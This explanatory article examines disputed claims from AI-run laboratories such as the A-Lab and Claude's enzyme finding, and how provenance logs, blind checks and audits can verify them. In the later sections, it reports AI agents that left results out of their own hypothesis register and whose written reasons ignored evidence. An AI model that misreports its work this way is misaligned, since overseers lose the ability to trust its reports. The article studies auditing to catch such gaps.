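In 2026 Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They had re-analysed the original diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the 40 other successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, because known compounds could also explain the patterns. The total is now 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 products as in the critics' table, which included the two made by hand.)

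The correction also says that "new" means new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and that readers could have misinterpreted the original wording. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which had "novel materials" in its title and stated that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe the correction as a retraction of the novelty claims, which seems fair.

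The corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, defines success more carefully. A target counts as made if the pattern can be fitted satisfactorily only when the target is included, even if the sample contains a lot of other material. The target can be ordered or partly disordered.

Its supplement also lists earlier reports of each target or a close relative. Counting the entries gives this result:

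| | Made or possibly made | Not made |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related composition | 38 | 6 |
| No earlier report found | 4 | 9 |

The first column includes the four inconclusive targets and the two made by hand. The success rate is 86% for targets with an earlier report and 31% for those without one. This comparison is exploratory, and the compounds with earlier reports may simply be the easiest to make. Still, someone using such a laboratory to make unfamiliar materials shouldn't expect it to succeed 63% of the time.

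### What each side can fairly claim

The A-Lab's team can claim that the laboratory planned and ran 353 recipes with little human help, and that its active-learning program improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had started with no yield. The best example is the calcium iron phosphate CaFe2P2O9. Its first recipes produced glassy samples and then, at a lower temperature, two stable phosphates with little tendency to react further. The program tried other combinations of ingredients, found one that formed a more reactive intermediate, and reached a yield of 75%.

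This is also the only one of the 36 products in which Leeman and colleagues found none of the four errors they identified. A paper describing the compound as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, appeared after the A-Lab's team had submitted their own. The laboratory therefore seems to have found a way to make the compound without a published recipe, which is valuable even though the compound was no longer new when the A-Lab paper came out. Most of the laboratory's successes needed less searching, since 30 of the 36 confirmed targets came from the recipes based on the literature.

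The critics can claim that they were right about the headline result, since the A-Lab's team no longer maintains that the compounds were new to science. The team also concedes in the corrected paper that automated interpretation may not identify mixtures conclusively, but it doesn't accept that most of its identifications were wrong. The team had the original measurements, which is an advantage over digitised plots, although X-ray diffraction alone can't settle every case.

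They also still disagree about whether a few of the compounds are new. For example, the search in the supplement found no earlier report of CaNi(PO3)4 or KBaPrWO6. Leeman and colleagues regard the first as an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and they consider the fit for the second too poor to prove anything.

Much of the remaining dispute is about whether making a disordered version of the target counts as making the target. It may for a chemist who only needs a powder of a certain composition. But it is a weaker test of the computer's prediction, because the stability was calculated for the ordered structure. It also isn't a discovery if the disordered material is already in the literature.

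### A second method and a blind expert

A laboratory can guard against the A-Lab's problems with four checks, starting with a second method of measurement. This method should be able to distinguish the claimed material from the most likely alternative. Measuring the composition of the Mg3NiO4 sample, for instance, would not have helped, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. Neutron diffraction may work better for elements that are hard to distinguish with X-rays, because neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, and this scattering can differ more between neighbouring elements in the periodic table.

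Composition measurements are valuable when the proportions of elements might have changed during synthesis. The A-Lab's team measured 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom in a failed target, instead of the 0.66 expected from the recipe, because much of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace. Leeman and colleagues point out that several chemical societies require composition data for any new material. These data usually describe the average of the whole sample, so they reveal little about a target that makes up only 51% of it. The laboratory should purify such a sample first or measure individual grains.

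The two methods also need to be independent. If each gives a false identification 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. But if both rely on the same faulty computed structure, they may be wrong together nearly 10% of the time.

The second check is to have an expert interpret the pattern without knowing the expected answer. Leeman and colleagues criticise what they call a positive testing strategy, in which researchers look only for evidence that the hoped-for material is present. To avoid this, the laboratory can give the expert the pattern, the ingredients and the heating conditions, but not the target. The expert then lists every combination of known compounds, including unreacted ingredients, that could explain the pattern. The A-Lab's team did the most important part of this check when it looked for known alternatives in its re-analysis, but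 it was checking its own claims.

The laboratory can mix samples of known materials into the expert's batch to measure how often the expert and the software are wrong. If there are too many results for an expert to read, checking a random sample will give a rough estimate of the software's reliability. Even if the software is correct on all 20 results in a sample, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 14%. An expert should therefore individually check each result that the laboratory intends to announce as a new material.

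### Searching for earlier reports

A novelty search checks whether anyone has already made the material, under any name or formula. The A-Lab's target InSb3Pb4O13 is listed in the ICSD as Pb2(In0.5Sb1.5)O6.5. Doubling the numbers in the ICSD formula gives the same composition as the target, but a text search for the target's formula would miss the entry. The laboratory should search by the ratio of the elements, allow for small differences, and look for known mixtures whose range of compositions includes the target. It should also compare structures, treating elements that could share positions as interchangeable.

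A compound's absence from one database is weak evidence that it is new. Leeman and colleagues note that the ICSD lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones. Several of the earlier reports in the A-Lab's supplement have no ICSD entry. A specialist in the relevant family of materials should also read the literature, and repeat the search just before publication. One of the A-Lab's targets appeared in a paper in September 2022, about a month before the release of the Materials Project data that the team used.

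Researchers who claim to have made a new material should also explain how it differs from known ones in structure, composition or some other respect, as Leeman and colleagues ask. Slightly changing the proportions of a familiar mixture may create a material nobody has made before, but few chemists would be impressed unless its properties also changed.

### Testing for leakage from training data

Leakage occurs when a model's training data contain the answer it is supposed to predict. The A-Lab's recipe models were meant to infer recipes from those of similar materials. If the training data include the target's own recipe, as with Zn2Cr3FeO8, success may show only that the model can retrieve that recipe.

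A material can be well known to chemists and still be absent from a model's training data. Making such a material is a fair test of the model but not a discovery, which is roughly what the A-Lab's team now claims for most of its targets.

To test for leakage, the laboratory searches the training data for each target and its close relatives, using the same flexible matching as in the novelty search. It then removes the matches, retrains the model and checks whether the model still proposes a recipe that works. Most laboratories can't do this with a large language model, because they can't retrain it or see its training data. They can instead ask the developer to search the training data, or test the model on results first published after its training ended, if the model can't find those results on the web.

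### Two later disputes

A similar disagreement followed the 2025 publication of MatterGen, a Microsoft generative model that proposes crystal structures with requested properties. To test it, the team and its collaborators made one of its proposals, TaCr2O6, and reported that the structure matched the prediction except for some disorder between the tantalum and chromium atoms. In a preprint that year, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the product was a disordered compound first reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. The case combines the A-Lab's problems with disorder, novelty and leakage in one material. Even if Juelsholt is right, a single compound can't show how often the model's other proposals are new.

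The dispute over an enzyme system in September 2026 is different because the earlier work was unpublished. Anthropic announced that AI agents based on its language model Claude had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses, next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, scientists asked for interesting new examples of these enzymes, and 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a huge database. They picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20, and one agent noticed the pattern. The pattern resembles the microbial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

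Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as one in his own unpublished work. He had used Claude extensively in that research. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with the model.

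A literature search could not have found Mestre's work. His dated drafts could show whether he had the finding first, but not whether Claude learned it from him, since two groups studying the same enzymes may find the same thing independently. To settle that, an independent auditor would need to search Claude's training data for his conversations and check what information the 950 agents could reach. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had raised a related problem in July, noting that at least one celebrated AI result had re-derived a mechanism that a human laboratory had established but not yet published.

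None of this shows whether the pattern is real or what it does. Other biologists can check the sequences, but they will need laboratory experiments to discover the system's function. In the Scripps News article, outside scientists call the results interesting but preliminary, and the work had not been peer reviewed. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) calls the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone, but she also reports that the company doesn't know what the system does. For now the result is exploratory, and whether Claude found it independently remains unresolved.

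## Keeping records and reporting the result

Mestre's dated drafts could show when he reached his finding, but outsiders can't check what Claude had seen. Readers of a closed-loop laboratory's paper have a similar problem, because the paper presents the finding and leaves out most of the search that led to it. A provenance record makes the search visible by linking a result to the data, instruments, software versions, decisions and approvals behind it. Luo and colleagues found that auditors detect far more faults when they have the logs and code than when they have only the paper.

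### What the record must hold

| Entry | What a reader can check with it |
|---|---|
| Every experiment started, including failed and aborted ones, with the reason it ended | Whether the laboratory dropped unwelcome results |
| The rule, score or person that chose each experiment | How the search favoured some recipes over others |
| Versions of models and software, prompts and settings | Whether something changed halfway through |
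| Sample history, instrument calibration and the conditions actually reached | Whether the machines did what the software ordered |
| Approvals, refusals and overrides, with names | Where people steered the campaign |
| Each hypothesis and analysis, with its date and the results available at that moment | Which data can test which claim |

A laboratory should record why each experiment ended, because discarding a run for its poor yield selects the results, while losing one to a broken pump usually doesn't. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes a ledger for machine-learning experiments that marks every trial as kept, discarded or failed. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose a ledger that also distinguishes between bad proposals by the AI system, actions blocked by a safety check, and device failures. Much of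 their system is still a design, and they have not validated it on laboratory hardware.

Records of physical steps need more than a message that the software sent a command. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for evidence that the step physically took place, such as the measured volume of liquid. In the glue example, the command log would have looked normal even though the nozzle was blocked.

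The necessary information may also be held by different organisations. *Beyond FAIR Data* (2026) reports that microscopy facilities commonly keep the instrument files, while individual users often keep the sample histories. Records could easily be split the same way at cloud laboratories, so the contract should require both parties to use the same sample identifiers.

Other people often can't rerun an analysis without knowing which software versions it used. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 10,388 biomedical analysis notebooks whose listed software could be installed. Only 1,203 ran without an error, and 879 (about 8%) reproduced the original result. Missing software libraries were the most common cause of failure.

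### Who writes the record

Some developers ask the AI agent to keep its own log. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes instructing an agent to add a new entry for every session and never to delete, overwrite or summarise the old ones. This helps the agent resume long tasks, but the log's reliability depends on the agent recording its work accurately.

In Brueckner and colleagues' system, the research assistant writes a notebook of its hypotheses and conclusions, while a separate program watches its actions and logs every file they touch. The assistant has no tool that can write to this log. The company that makes the software wrote the paper and acknowledges in it that the log doesn't yet capture the software environment.

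A log also needs protection from later changes. One method is a hash chain, in which each entry carries a short fingerprint calculated from its own text and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is a function that gives a completely different output if even one character of the input changes. If someone edits entry 200, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. But the owner of the log could edit the entry and recalculate the whole chain. To prevent this, the laboratory can deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside registry daily. The registry can't learn anything useful about the experiments from the fingerprint. The chain still can't show that the laboratory entered everything.

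### The PROV standard

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general format for provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) uses three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a sample, a file or even an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened, so the word covers more than AI agents. Named relations connect the three:

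| PROV relation | Example from a campaign |
|---|---|
| used | Analysis 12 used the yields from experiments 1 to 310 |
| wasGeneratedBy | Hypothesis 23 came from analysis 12 |
| wasAssociatedWith | The AI research agent carried out analysis 12 |
| actedOnBehalfOf | The AI research agent worked for the project leader |
| wasDerivedFrom | The paper's main claim is a revision of hypothesis 23 |

A reader can follow these links backwards from a claim. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart. She traces the chart to a government dataset, the steps that turned the data into a picture, and the person who carried them out.

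A plan is also an entity in PROV, with its own history, so the record can show when someone wrote the plan for a confirmation run, who changed it, and whether the machines followed it.

The links in a log may show that an agent opened the control data, but not that its conclusion depended on those data. PROV also lets the laboratory decide what to record, so a file can follow the standard and still omit fifty failed experiments.

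### Extensions for AI agents

PROV has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds types for the AI agent, its tools, the model, each call to the model, the prompt and the response. A reader can then ask what data led to a decision, how the decision changed later work, which outputs it affected, and where an error began.

The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, an agent built on GPT-4o chooses settings for the next one, based partly on its earlier decisions, so one mistake can spread through the whole part. The evaluation was preliminary, and the live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished. The software recorded the model's name and settings, but for the agent itself it recorded only an identifier and a name, although the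 format allows more.

Many closed-loop laboratories use an optimiser that takes no prompts. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) raises the question of whether a retrained model counts as a new version. In Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate model changes after every batch of results, so the laboratory should save the model's state at each choice of experiment, or whatever is needed to rebuild that state.

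*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes software that does part of this. For each suggestion from its model, it stores the acquisition function, score, predicted result and uncertainty, when available. A reader could use these to work out why a laboratory tried recipe B before recipe A. The software's audit log is much weaker because it shortens the inputs, carries on if an entry fails to save, and offers a view of only the 50 latest events. At ten events per experiment, that view would cover only the last five experiments.

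### An example with 400 experiments

Suppose a paper reports that a magnesium salt raises the yield of a reaction by 9 points, averaged over a campaign of 400 experiments. A reader searches the log to find where this hypothesis first appears. After experiment 40, the AI agent wrote that "salts may matter". It first named magnesium in hypothesis 23, after experiment 310, by which time it had read all the earlier results. The early note is too vague to count as a prediction, because a result for almost any salt would have fitted it.

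| Experiments | What the log shows | Value as a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–310 | The agent used these results to form the hypothesis | None |
| 311–370 | The optimiser chose the recipes and put the salt in 55 of 60 | Weak, because few recipes lack the salt and the others differ in many ways |
| 371–376 | A pump failed and staff aborted the runs | None, but the report must list them |
| 377–400 | The laboratory had registered a plan for 12 samples with the salt and 12 without, in random order | A proper test |

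Only the last 24 experiments form a confirmation run. If they show a gain of 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9. The salt probably helps, but the 9-point gain in the paper comes mostly from data that suggested the claim.

Whether a result is new evidence about a hypothesis depends on when the agent could first read it, not on when the machines ran the experiment. If samples 305 to 310 had still been in the incubator when the agent wrote hypothesis 23, their yields would have been new evidence. Clocks on different instruments can disagree, so Zhang and colleagues want the ledger to record the difference between them and how that difference changes over time.

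The reader should also look at the other 22 hypotheses. If the laboratory had tested all 23 in separate confirmation runs and reported only this one, the report would have been misleading even though the date of the hypothesis was correct.

Takahara and Mizoguchi built a register that would make such a search easy (*Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, 2026). Each hypothesis has its own number and a hash-chained history of evidence, verdicts and changes in the agent's stated belief. A refined hypothesis gets a new number, so it can't be backdated to a vaguer one. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its stated probability is at least 80%, and as refuted only if that probability is 20% or less.

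In one run on crystal structures, the agent registered 16 hypotheses and settled or shelved all of them. The evidence never overturned a hypothesis that began with a probability above 70%. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that either these were good ideas or the agent didn't test them hard enough. The agent also judged its own evidence, all the tasks were computational, and each comparison had only three runs per condition. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results, so someone reading only the register would have got a false picture of the work.

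### Labels for claims

A laboratory can put most of this information into a short label beside each claim:

| Label | When to use it | What to state with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Someone chose the claim or the analysis after seeing the data | How many experiments, hypotheses and analyses the search covered |
| Confirmed internally | The same laboratory tested the claim in a confirmation run | Date of the plan, result with its uncertainty, and all earlier attempts |
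| Replicated elsewhere | An independent team repeated the test with its own materials and equipment | Who did it, what differed, and any attempts that failed |

The label belongs to the claim, not to the paper. For the magnesium salt, the report might read:

- The salt raises the yield. Confirmed internally: gain of 5 points, 95% interval 1 to 9, 24 measurements, one attempt, 23 hypotheses considered.
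- The salt works by stabilising the catalyst. Exploratory: one of four explanations considered, none tested.

Vaccaro's preregistration template has researchers declare which analyses are confirmatory and which are exploratory. A laboratory should describe the size of its search with several counts, since 400 experiments, 23 hypotheses and 90 analyses are counts of different kinds of search. If people steered the work and nobody knows how many ideas they considered, the label should list that number as unknown. The laboratory should state separately whether a result is new, because the A-Lab could confirm that it had made a compound even if the compound was already known.

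### What journals, conferences and funders require

Journals have mostly agreed on two rules, that authors must disclose their use of AI and that an AI system can't be an author. The medical journals in the table come from *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* and *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, all from 2026:

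| Field | Journals with guidance on AI | Require disclosure | Explicitly bar AI authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| Endocrinology | 84 | 79 | 78 |
| Orthopaedics and general medicine | 29 | 28 | 22 |

The usual reason for barring AI authors is that an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. As an experiment, a conference at Stanford University instead required an AI system as first author of every paper, but few other organisers seem to have adopted the rule. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose any use of language models in submissions for its 2026 meeting.

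These rules deal mainly with writing, and a laboratory could meet many of them with one sentence. In *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Aldawsari (2026) criticises yes-or-no statements that treat AI help with grammar the same as AI help with interpreting data, and proposes more detailed disclosure for riskier uses. *Disclosure is not documentation* also finds that current policies vary and are only partly workable. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the logs and code of AI-generated research, which is much more than the usual statement provides.

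Funders have focused their AI rules on grant applications. Since September 2025, NIH has not considered an application to be the applicants' original ideas if AI substantially developed it. Its data-sharing policy, in force since 2023, excludes laboratory notebooks and preliminary analyses from the data that researchers must plan to share, which could exclude most of an agent's log. Drug companies face stricter rules. US regulations on electronic records require time-stamped audit trails in which a change can't hide the earlier entry.

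### Whether authors obey

Researchers use AI much more often than they disclose it. BMJ Group has required disclosure since April 2024, but AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* that only 5.7% of 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of its journals disclosed any use of AI. A conference abstract by the same team, *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, cites surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers reported using AI in their research. The figures aren't directly comparable, since someone who uses AI for one project may not use it for every manuscript, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

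Disclosure is even rarer in published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI to help with writing, or about 0.1%. By early 2025 the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%. They estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

That ratio is rough. He and Bu compared the estimated proportion of AI-written content with the proportion of papers that disclosed AI use, which are different quantities. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements, but some journals ask for them in a cover letter. Some of the papers probably predate their journal's policy. The detection method can't distinguish light AI editing from whole sections written by AI, and it may misclassify formulaic human prose as AI text.

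More direct evidence comes from a 2025 *Nature* survey of 5,000 researchers, cited in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*. Among mid-career respondents, 17% admitted using AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. All this evidence concerns writing, so it doesn't show how often laboratories hide an agent's part in choosing experiments or analyses. It is still a good reason not to rely on voluntary statements about the agent's part.

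### The limits of a complete log

A complete log can be too long for anyone to read. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) suggests tagging each action by its phase, such as data collection, hypothesis formation or analysis, so that readers can search for what they need. An auditor can also check a random sample of entries against the raw instrument files. If 20 of 400 entries are false, a sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one entry is false, the chance is 15%. The auditor should therefore read every entry behind the main claim and sample the rest.

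An agent's written reasons may not reflect what drove its choices. Takahara and Mizoguchi cite an analysis of agents' working records that found they ignored evidence in about two thirds of cases and revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter. An optimiser's score is a more trustworthy explanation because it determines the next experiment. With a language model, an auditor can change one input, rerun the step several times and see whether the choice changes, as Luo and colleagues did when they reversed the test scores.

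Exact repetition may be impossible if the model's output varies or its provider has withdrawn it. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* sets out weaker standards. A second run need only reach equivalent decisions or statistically equivalent results, or an auditor need only be able to reconstruct the evidence behind each decision. The laboratory should state which of these standards its records can support.

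### Independent audit under confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to guard their logs, which may contain recipes worth millions or, in a few cases, results that need restricted release. But Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that several of the best-funded companies in the field have published little peer-reviewed validation, and they want industry to meet the same demands for provenance as public laboratories. There are several ways to check a private log:

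| Option | What the public gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit daily fingerprints of the log | Proof of when the entries existed, if the company later opens them | Nobody has checked the contents |
| Publish a ledger without the underlying files | Enough detail to recalculate the reported figures | Readers can't compare the ledger with the raw data |
| Let an auditor read everything on the company's own computers | The auditor's conclusions | The public must trust the auditor |
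| Leave a sealed copy with a third party | A full check if a dispute arises | The copy may never be opened, and could leak |

*Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* gives a working example of a published ledger. Its release leaves out large data files and private run logs but includes the decision, measurements and reference numbers for each trial, so readers can recalculate the reported governance figures. A chemistry company could publish a similar ledger with coded names for its ingredients, though a competitor might guess what some of the ingredients are.

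For an important claim, a full reading by an auditor is the strongest of these options, especially if the company has also deposited fingerprints from the start. The company shouldn't choose the auditor on its own, because an auditor who hopes for more work may be reluctant to criticise a client. A journal, funder or customer could choose the auditor, with the company paying a fixed fee in advance. The contract should let the company correct factual errors and remove trade secrets from the auditor's report, but not block its conclusions.

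For the magnesium campaign, the auditor could publish four facts without revealing the recipe: the hypothesis first appeared after experiment 310, the plan existed before experiment 377, all 24 planned measurements are in the analysis, and the log contains no other attempt to confirm the claim. The auditor could also ask the laboratory to remake a few samples while someone watches, since even a perfect log can't reveal an instrument that was wrong throughout. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping agents' full reasoning, data and code at least temporarily, so that later analysis can find incompetence or fraud. Laboratories should keep these records beyond the period when others are likely to try to reproduce the result, because a failed replication is often the first reason anyone has to open the log.
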